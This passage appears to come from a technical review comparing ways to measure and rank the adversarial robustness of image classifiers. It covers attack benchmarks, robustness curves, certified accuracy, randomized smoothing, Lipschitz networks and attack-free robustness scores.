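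Risse and colleagues also prove that robustness curves can cross in any pattern. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second. The proof puts all the data on a line, with one class close to the first classifier's boundary and the other class close to the second's. We can then choose the two sets of distances separately, so that the classifiers lose accuracy alternately as the budget grows. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that a ranking at one budget will hold at another, but it doesn't show how often the curves of real models cross.

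*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that among stronger networks, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, beat standard PGD training under white-box attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. Those budgets are about 13/255 and 38/255, so the ranking changed well above the budget usually tested.

A curve can also show that a model does well only at the budget it was trained for. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained at a budget of 0.1 on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing, and both curves bent at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundaries only just past the tested budget.

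### How good the attack has to be

A robustness curve is only as accurate as the attack used to measure it. To rank attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in *AttackBench*. They gave each attack the same maximum number of queries, where a query is either a forward pass, which computes the network's output, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient.

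For each image they take the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These distances define a best-known curve, and an attack scores well if its own curve is close to it:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, $A$ is the area under the attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^{*}$ is the area under the best-known curve. An attack that never succeeds within that range has area $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ and scores 0. An attack that finds the smallest known perturbation on every image scores 1.

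For example, take four images, one of which the model mislabels without any perturbation. The smallest known perturbations for the other three are 2, 4 and 6, and the tested attack finds 3, 4 and 8. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 6 and the no-success area is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The best-known area is (0 + 2 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3. The attack's area is (0 + 3 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3.25, with the 8 counted as 6 because the area stops at $\varepsilon_0$. The attack scores (4.5 − 3.25)/(4.5 − 3), or 83%. Averaging this score over a set of models gives the attack's global optimality.

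The scores varied widely, even between versions of the same attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Someone who downloads the wrong version could badly overestimate a model's robustness, even without choosing a weak attack.

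### Adversarial Frontiers

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time and doesn't rank defences. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, combines attacks into an ensemble and uses it to rank 30 robust models by their robustness curves.

Scionis and colleagues call the best curve known for a model its attack frontier. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, though not every attack works for every norm. Most can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Running every attack in all these ways, up to the limit of 1,000 queries per run, would give the frontier but take a lot of computation, so they look for a selection that takes less and comes close.

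Starting from an empty ensemble, a program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack in the pool would most raise the ensemble's average optimality per extra query. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query version uses 2,400 on APGD with the DLR loss, 800 on APGD with cross-entropy and 800 on another attack, FMN. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so a tester can start with a small ensemble and continue the same run later. AutoAttack's query count, by contrast, depends on the model, since robust images have to go through more of its attacks. Under ℓ∞, it ranged from 192 to 6,691 queries on the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing.

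The 12,000-query ensemble came at least as close to the attack frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 of those models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. This comparison somewhat favours the new ensemble, because it belongs to the pool that defines the frontier. AutoAttack also doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to connect its results at ten budgets with straight lines.

A simpler comparison uses robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budgets. The new ensemble is clearly the stronger test under ℓ2, where it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. AutoAttack is still slightly stronger under ℓ∞, where the ensemble matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average.

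### Ranking defences by the whole curve

To score a defence, Scionis and colleagues build a second frontier. For each image, they take the largest minimum perturbation that any model in the comparison achieved:

$$d_{\text{def}}(x) = \max_{f}\; d(x; f)$$

The curve made from these distances is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the defence frontier, both measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

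In the example with models A and B, the frontier distances are 3, 9, 10, 20 and 21, with a mean of 12.6. Model A's DOI is 8/12.6, or 63%, and model B's is 10/12.6, or 79%. The frontier uses the better model for each image, so it can outperform every real model. Here it classifies all five images correctly before any attack, while A and B classify four each.

Of the 30 models, 20 are for CIFAR-10 (labelled C1 to C20) and ten are for ImageNet (I1 to I10). Most come from RobustBench. Scionis and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 images under four norms, including ℓ0 and ℓ1, for which RobustBench has no rankings.

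They first ran AutoAttack at ten different budgets to check how much the usual ranking depends on the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

These counts make the instability look a little worse than it is. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, seven of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a model in that group can move five places by gaining or losing a few percentage points. The ranking also becomes a ranking by clean accuracy as the budget approaches zero, so any model whose training sacrificed clean accuracy for robustness is bound to change rank.

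But some of the reversals are much too large to explain this way. At the standard ℓ2 budget, C19, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, has 70.3% robust accuracy, while C9, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, has 58.9%. At larger ℓ2 budgets C9 overtakes C19, and it has the higher DOI, 60.4 against 59.5. On ImageNet, I3 leads I1 by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255, but I1 leads at larger budgets and their DOIs are nearly equal, at 75.0 and 74.1.

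Ranking by DOI can also put a different model first. C6, a network trained on generated images, has the highest ℓ∞ DOI on CIFAR-10, 87.7. At 8/255 it ranks third in robust accuracy, with 66.7% against 67.9% for C4 and 67.8% for C19. It trails both by only about a dozen images, while its DOI is almost four points higher than C4's.

### Changing the norm

C6's first place also depends on the norm. The table shows DOI ranks among the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

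| Model | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd | 3rd | 7th | 15th |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |

The obvious explanation is that each model does best against what it trained for. That is part of it, but C6 drops even among models with the same kind of training. Twelve of the 20 trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone, and under ℓ2 C6 is tenth of those twelve. (The differences are small in places: only 6.3 points of DOI separate sixth place from sixteenth under ℓ2.)

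Changing the norm can reverse the ranking of two linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by the sign of the total. Göpfert and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or squeezes such a classifier's robustness curve, but the amount differs between classifiers. If a classifier uses a single colour value, its distances are the same in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If it gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its ℓ∞ distances are about 55 times smaller than its ℓ2 distances, because an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every value at once. The second classifier could easily be more robust than the first under ℓ2 but less robust under ℓ∞. In a neural network, changing the norm can also change the shape of the curve.

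DOI ranks vary much less across norms on ImageNet. All ten models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and no model's rank differs by more than three places between any two norms. The same three models, I4, I9 and I10, are in the top four under every norm. So the norm doesn't always matter as much as it does in the CIFAR-10 table, and we can't assume that table is typical of models with similar training.

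### What the average hides

The DOI is meant to rank defences without anybody choosing a budget. The area formula shows what it does instead. Both areas run far enough to include every distance, so

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\text{mean minimum perturbation of the model}}{\text{mean minimum perturbation of the defence frontier}}$$

Under a given norm, the denominator is the same for every model, so the DOI ranks models in the same order as their mean minimum perturbation. Researchers were already reporting that mean for minimum-norm attacks years earlier. *Adversarial Frontiers* adds a better estimate of the distances and a common percentage scale.

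Scionis and colleagues list the index's dependence on the set of models as a limitation. A strong new model would lower every other model's DOI, but it couldn't change the order of the existing models, because their mean distances would stay the same.

But very different sets of distances can give the same mean. Model B has a higher DOI than model A because of two images that withstand perturbations of 20/255 and 21/255. If we measure the area only up to 8/255, A scores higher, by 6.4 to 5.0. A also has the higher median distance, by 10 to 6. The DOI still depends on a choice of budgets, though a less visible one, because it gives equal weight to every budget from zero up to the largest distance that any model achieved on any image. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger at small or large perturbations, and say that users should consider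 which part of the curve matters to them.

Another summary would be the share of the budget range over which one curve beats the other. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines such an index for curves under random noise, after rescaling them. We would still have to decide where the range ends, because on unscaled budgets model B leads over more of the range up to 21/255, but model A leads over more of it up to 12/255.

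Attack failures also distort a mean distance more than they distort robust accuracy. If an attack misses a perturbation at a fixed budget, robust accuracy is too high by one image. If a minimum-norm attack misses it and returns a distance ten times too large, that image adds ten times as much to the mean as it should. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot faithfully test defences that obscure their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such cases. A defence of this kind could get a falsely high DOI, and its inflated distances would raise the defence frontier and lower every other model's score. The pool can include gradient-free attacks, but until it does, the DOI is best used only for the kinds of models that RobustBench admits.

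### Other ways to summarise a curve

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, separate robustness from clean accuracy. They observed that accuracy under attack falls roughly exponentially with the size $D$ of the perturbation, which they measure as the root-mean-square change per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale:

$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D},\qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

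The half-distortion $D_{1/2}$ is the perturbation size that halves a model's initial accuracy, much like a radioactive half-life. A model with low clean accuracy can have a large half-distortion. Among 16 ImageNet models, AlexNet had a clean accuracy of 56.8% and a white-box half-distortion of 0.19, while one version of ResNet-50 had 77.9% and 0.10. Putting these numbers into the formula gives curves that cross at a distortion of about 0.1, with ResNet-50 more accurate at smaller distortions and AlexNet more accurate at larger ones.

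Maho and colleagues also report a separate half-distortion for a black-box attack, which is higher for ResNet-50 (2.77) than for AlexNet (2.17). The exponential formula fitted their data closely, but it can't describe a curve like model A's, which stays flat and then drops.

In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) also account for the model's confidence. At each of ten budgets up to the usual limit, they look for the perturbation that leaves the smallest margin between the probability of the correct class and that of the most probable other class. They count the margin as zero if the model mislabels the image. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under the curve of margin against budget, averaged over images. It can distinguish a model that barely classifies an image correctly from one that does so by a wide margin.

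Hypervolume can also reverse the ranking given by robust accuracy. Of three ResNet-18 networks tested under ℓ∞, the one with the highest robust accuracy (57.71%) had the lowest hypervolume (0.364), and the one with the lowest robust accuracy (54.70%) had the highest (0.462). When Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic images from the training of the network with the highest hypervolume, its robust accuracy fell to 40.84% and its hypervolume rose to 0.563. They suspect that overconfidence raised the hypervolume. If so, this is a serious weakness in a measure of robustness, since scaling up a model's logits is enough to raise its confidence.

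*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including attacks not defined by a norm, such as shifting colours or bending the image slightly. Since some attacks are much harder to resist than others, it compares each model's accuracy with that of a ResNet-18 trained against the same attack. If a model keeps 40% accuracy where the ResNet-18 keeps 50%, its competitiveness ratio for that attack is 80. A model's overall score is either its average ratio or its worst.

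The best average was 67.76, from a model that trained against three norms. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, which means every model did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average. Dai and colleagues also compute a stability constant, which measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. Their benchmark covers far more kinds of attack than the DOI does, but its average likewise depends on which attacks and strengths it includes.

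### When the application sets the budget

Supporters of a single budget can rightly reply that if a system's owner knows an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8/255, the rest of the curve is irrelevant. Model A is then the right choice, despite its lower DOI. Many changes in the models' order may also just reflect the budgets the models were trained for. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found that robustness did not carry over from one budget to another and attributed this to the mismatch between training and test budgets.

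The usual budgets didn't come from an application, and Risse and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has given reasons for them. They suggest looking at how far apart images from different classes are. On CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes differ by 0.27 in ℓ∞. An attacker who can change each image by half that, about 34/255, can make the two identical, and no classifier can then be right about both. For a set of German traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, and the same problem starts at about 9/255. A budget of 8/255 is therefore close to the limit for the traffic signs but only about a quarter of the limit for CIFAR-10. The change of order between TRADES and standard PGD training at 0.15 happens above the CIFAR-10 limit, which makes it less worrying.

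Sometimes the curves give the same ranking at every budget. Under ℓ∞, C6's measured curve lies above C9's throughout, even though C6 was attacked with 12,000 queries per image and C9 with only 4,000. More queries could only lower C9's curve. Both curves are still upper bounds, so a new attack could change the ranking by lowering C6's curve more than C9's.

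## The case for certificates and attack-free scores

Every robust accuracy figure so far, whether at one budget or along a curve, depends on how well an attack searched. To compare models without relying on a search, some researchers look for a certificate for each image, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the model's label. Others compute a score from the network's features or slopes, which is usually quicker but doesn't prove that the label is safe from attack.

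Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a given norm and budget changes the label. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that models that look robust today may fail against attacks that nobody has invented yet. No new attack can change the label of a certified image while staying within the norm and budget of the proof.

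A certificate proves only that a label is stable. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong, so certified accuracy leaves such images out. The paper also stresses that a model can be robust without being provably robust, and the reverse. A large network may resist every known attack and still be too complicated for anyone to prove it robust. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary, even if that distance is tiny and the classifier is easy to fool.

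### When two bounds settle an order

A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and the accuracy that remains after an attack. So for two models tested on the same images, with the same norm and budget,

$$\text{certified}(A) > \text{attacked}(B)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{robust}(A) > \text{robust}(B)$$

Suppose model A has a certified accuracy of 40%, and an attack reduces model B's accuracy to 38%. A's true robust accuracy is at least 40% and B's is at most 38%, so A is more robust, and no future attack or proof can change that. If the attack instead leaves B at 50%, either model could be more robust, because B's true robust accuracy might be 48% or 30%, and A's might be well above 40%. A stronger attack on B or a better proof for either model could settle the question.

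### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier, because it only needs to run it. It builds a new, "smoothed" classifier out of an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise to every colour value of every copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on each noisy copy, and return the label with the most votes.
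3. Use the vote count to calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the winner's true share, meaning the share it would get from infinitely many copies.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the image up to an ℓ2 radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula above assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the general theorem in 2019, which also uses the runner-up's share. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) gives this general version.

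For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of a picture "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least about 89%. In a normal distribution, about 89% of values fall below 1.23 standard deviations above the mean, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.23, or about 0.61. The picture counts toward certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 but not at a budget of 1.

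The proof works because moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. In the worst case, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the winner's share falls by the distance divided by σ. Moving the image by 0.61 can therefore lower this value from 1.23 to about zero, where "cat" has half the votes and another label could tie with it.

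The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on the share is about 99.93%, so the radius can't exceed 3.2σ. The certificate is also probabilistic. With the usual error level of 0.001, we should expect up to ten wrong certificates among 10,000 images, which hardly affects a ranking.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, every copy goes through a denoising network with 50 million parameters and then a classifier with 87 million. Certifying the full test set this way would take 100 million runs. The denoiser is used because ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images, but it adds its own errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that it estimates the noise incorrectly and produces images unlike the classifier's training data, which lowers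 certified accuracy.

Someone also has to choose the noise level σ. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii. The ranking of two smoothed models at one budget may therefore partly reflect their noise levels. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

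### Proofs from the network's own calculations

Formal verification uses the network's weights instead of votes. A complete verifier either proves an image robust or finds a counterexample, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. An incomplete verifier is faster but may not reach an answer.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest incomplete method. It starts with the range that each colour value may take and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible logit of every other class, the image is robust. But the ranges are often much too wide. If two units each copy a value between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference between the copies is always 0, but IBP treats them as independent and puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. This slack builds up over many layers until the verifier can't prove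 anything. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore reports an incomplete verifier's results alongside accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on what a complete verifier could certify.

A third approach limits how steeply the network can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. If $m$ is the gap between the two highest logits, the label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

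$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With $L=1$ and logits of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is about 0.35, and computing it takes a single run of the network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$ for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. If each of twenty layers could double a change, $L$ would be $2^{20}$, or about a million, and the radius would be close to zero. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by holding every layer to a constant of 1.

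LipNeXt is one such network. Hu and colleagues certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 with one version, and 22.4% at a budget of 1 with another. On CIFAR-10, their best version, trained partly on synthetic images, reached 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. For comparison, RobustBench's leading ℓ2 model correctly classifies 84.97% of test images under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.5 (about 127/255).

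Certified accuracy curves can cross too. A version of LipNeXt trained without synthetic images had certified accuracies of 73.2% at 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255, while an older network, AOL Large, had 64.0% and 49.0%. At the smaller budget, we can tell without running an attack that LipNeXt is more robust, because AOL Large's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 71.6%. At the larger budget, AOL Large has the higher certified accuracy, but we could prove it is more robust only if an attack brought LipNeXt below 49.0%.

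### Certified and attacked accuracy for the same networks

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives both bounds for several networks, so we can see how often the bounds are enough to rank them. Its method, AD-CERT, trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher while keeping the network's IBP ranges narrow. The paper compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST, a related method from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). The SortNet figures come from earlier work.

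| CIFAR-10 network | ℓ∞ budget | Clean | AutoAttack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CC-DIST | 2/255 | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| CC-DIST | 8/255 | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |

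At 2/255, CC-DIST has higher accuracy under AutoAttack, and AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. These ranges overlap, so neither result proves which network is more robust. Ranking by certified accuracy alone is no safer than ranking by an attack, because it favors networks that are easy to verify. At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.09 points below CC-DIST's accuracy under attack. Out of 10,000 images, breaking CC-DIST on more images or certifying AD-CERT on more, ten in total, would prove that AD-CERT is more robust.

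The teacher shows the problem most clearly. The verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the proved range runs from about 0% to 41.99%. This doesn't show that the teacher has no robustness. AutoAttack results suggest that it is more robust than the AD-CERT network that imitates it, and its accuracy on unmodified images is about 20 points higher.

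We can firmly conclude that SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network, is more robust at 8/255 than AD-CERT, CC-DIST and adversarial interpolation training, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to 36.45%. But we can't rank it against the old network by Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04%, let alone RobustBench's leader, at 73.71%. The condition works best for proving that weak models are weak. To rank the leaders, someone would have to certify one of them at over 70%.

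Proving that one network is more robust than another does not prove that its training method is better. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a network trained with IBP that has a certified accuracy of 35.3% at 8/255, and one trained with another method, TAPS, that keeps only 34.8% under attack. The IBP network is therefore more robust. But Melis and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 35.25% for a later version of TAPS or its variant STAPS. This is above the earlier TAPS network's upper bound of 34.8% and almost equal to the IBP network's certified accuracy, so it is unclear whether the IBP network is more robust than the later network.

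A good certificate in one norm also does not carry over to another. The network that the 2025 paper proposes has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, but its accuracy is only 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about twelve times the 36/255 budget. The network's ℓ2 certificates at 108/255, which cover 42.5% of images, do imply a guarantee in ℓ∞, but only up to about 1.95/255.

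### Scores without proofs

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness) is a 2018 attempt to get something like a Lipschitz certificate for ordinary networks. It measures how steeply the gap between two logits changes at random points near an image, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. Dividing the gap at the image by this slope estimates the size of the smallest successful perturbation. If the gap is 2 and the estimated slope is 4, the estimated distance is 0.5. But if the slope reaches 10 at a point the sample missed, the guaranteed distance is only 0.2. The estimate is therefore not a lower bound, and it isn't an upper bound either.

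Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change. For an image $x$, they compute the matrix

$$F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)(\nabla_x\log p_k)^{\top}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Its largest eigenvalue, written $\|F(x)\|$, shows how fast the probabilities change in the most sensitive direction. They average either this number or its reciprocal over the images. On CIFAR-10, the two versions compare with CLEVER and two attacks as follows. C&W is a gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, and the CLEVER column gives the slope, not the distance.

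| Network | CLEVER slope | Mean of $\|F\|$ | Mean of $1/\|F\|$ | C&W success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| ResNet18 | 1.99 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.93 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |

A higher $1/\|F\|$ means a more robust network, while in the other columns lower is better. The mean of $\|F\|$ gives the same order as CLEVER, and the mean of $1/\|F\|$ gives the same order as C&W. So the two versions of the score rank ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 in opposite orders, and PGD gives a third ranking. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because they had used a different attack in training. Four networks can be ranked in 24 ways, so one exact match in four comparisons (two versions of the score against two attacks) is weak evidence.

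The Fisher score also depends on the network's confidence. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 changes none of the predicted labels, but it turns the Fisher matrix into zeros and makes the network look perfectly robust. A milder form of this effect may explain the enormous value for VGG16, since a few images with a tiny $\|F\|$ can dominate an average of reciprocals. Scaling the logits doesn't change CLEVER's distance, because the gap and the slope grow by the same factor.

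ROBY and the Robustness Difference Index (RDI) use feature vectors, the lists of numbers that a network computes near its last layer. For ROBY, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) measure how tightly each class's vectors cluster around their centre and how far apart the centres are. They tested ten kinds of network and reported that ROBY matched the success rate of a strong gradient-based attack in 1% of the computing time.

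Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, object that ROBY rescales the distances separately for each model, so the results aren't comparable. Among six networks for handwritten digits, MobileNetV2 had the worst ROBY score but the second-lowest attack success rate. Their own index is

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}}{\max(D_{\text{between}},D_{\text{within}})}$$

$D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance from an image's vector to its class centre, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. If $D_{\text{within}}$ is 6 and $D_{\text{between}}$ is 10, the RDI is 0.4. RDI groups images by the class the model predicts, so it doesn't need correct labels. Unlike the encoder measures in the next section, it still needs a list of classes.

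In tests on five image datasets and one of spoken commands, RDI and average attack success rate ranked all 91 pairs of networks in the same order. Nothing in the formula guarantees this agreement. ROBY and RDI use only unmodified images, so two networks with identical features on those images get identical scores, even if one of them changes its label whenever a pixel changes. Any link between these scores and robustness must therefore come from the way people usually train networks.

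The score from Salvatore and colleagues has a geometric argument behind it. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that it labels "cat" with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. One estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

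$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure of dimension is 3 for three equal variances and about 1.5 for variances of 8, 1 and 1. Real photographs of one class fill about 10 dimensions. A standard CIFAR-10 network's manifold fills about 3,060 of the 3,072 available, so it passes close to almost every image, and an attacker needs only a small step to reach it. Across 18 networks, mostly from RobustBench, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust.

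This measure still involves some search, because sampling the manifold is much like running an attack with no budget. It also depends on the network's confidence. Robust networks typically give correctly labelled test images a probability of only 60 to 70%, so those images lie outside the manifold. Dimension also varies a lot between classes within one network, ranging from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog" in a network with 43.21% robust accuracy. The trend covers models from 0% to over 70% robust accuracy, but that doesn't make it precise enough to separate two models a point apart.

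### What agreement with attacks can show

Validating an attack-free score by its correlation with attack results is somewhat circular. If the score always ranks models in the same order as the attacks, its only advantage is speed. Where the rankings differ, the validation gives no reason to trust the score over the attacks, because it used the attacks as the standard of correctness.

RDI shows how an attack-free score can inherit the faults of the robust accuracy it is tested against. The PGD attack on CIFAR-10 took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a colour value at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the 0.1 budget. Square Attack succeeded more often than PGD on all six networks, even with only 200 queries. RobustBench treats a much smaller advantage for Square Attack as a warning sign. The networks were ordinary ones and the budget was three times the usual size, so a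 strong attack would probably have brought their accuracy close to 0%. RDI may have predicted how quickly networks fail under a weak attack rather than their robust accuracy.

The choice of attack also affected which model looked more robust. On CIFAR-100, PGD succeeded more often against AlexNet than against MobileNetV2 (92.54% to 88.21%), while Square Attack succeeded slightly more often against MobileNetV2 (85.47% to 84.87%). RDI gives the same ranking as PGD and the average of the four attacks. If Song and colleagues had used only Square Attack, RDI would have appeared to rank these two models incorrectly.

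Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared a ResNet18 with a copy trained against C&W. The copy's mean $\|F\|$ was about two thirds lower, and so was C&W's success rate, which fell from 93.64% to 29.60%. But PGD still succeeded 86.67% of the time. The Fisher score matched the improvement against C&W, which the copy had trained against, but greatly overstated the improvement against PGD. Salvatore and colleagues used the better standard because they measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

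The scores can still be useful despite this objection, because a score and an attack can fail for different reasons, and a disagreement between them can then be a warning. RDI, for instance, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't mislead it directly. Testing scores on pairs of models whose order the bounds have already settled also avoids the circularity. A score that ranks adversarial interpolation above SortNet at 8/255 is wrong, however well it correlates with PGD.

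Defenders of these scores say that they are quick to compute and help explain why a model fails. Song and colleagues report an average of 4.4 seconds for RDI and 133 seconds for PGD, which would make RDI useful for a first look at many candidate models. The Fisher score isn't generally faster than PGD. With access to the model's gradients, it took about three times as long as PGD on ResNet18 and a third longer on ViT-B-16. Zhang and colleagues instead call it a diagnostic tool and say that it should not replace attacks. That is reasonable, but a diagnostic tool needs evidence that it finds the cause of a failure, and a match with attack success rates doesn't show this.

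In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Dhairysheel Durgule tested another diagnosis that looks at the course of an attack as well as its result. He trained three copies of a small network on pictures of clothing, one normally and two against PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He recorded each step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 images the network had labelled correctly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
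|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Against PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Against PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose in nearly the same way for the two adversarially trained networks, to averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap between their robust accuracies and concludes that loss curves don't reliably show robustness. However, that gap is at a budget of 0.2. He recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust, with robust accuracies only 2.28 points apart.

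The gradients support Durgule's conclusion better, although the paper's abstract describes them as similar. He measured how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the one before, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. So the gradients behaved very differently in two networks with almost the same robust accuracy at that budget. The step at which each image first failed separated the three networks best, but this is hardly a new measure, because robust accuracy already counts the images that never fail.

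## The case for measuring an encoder without labels or a task

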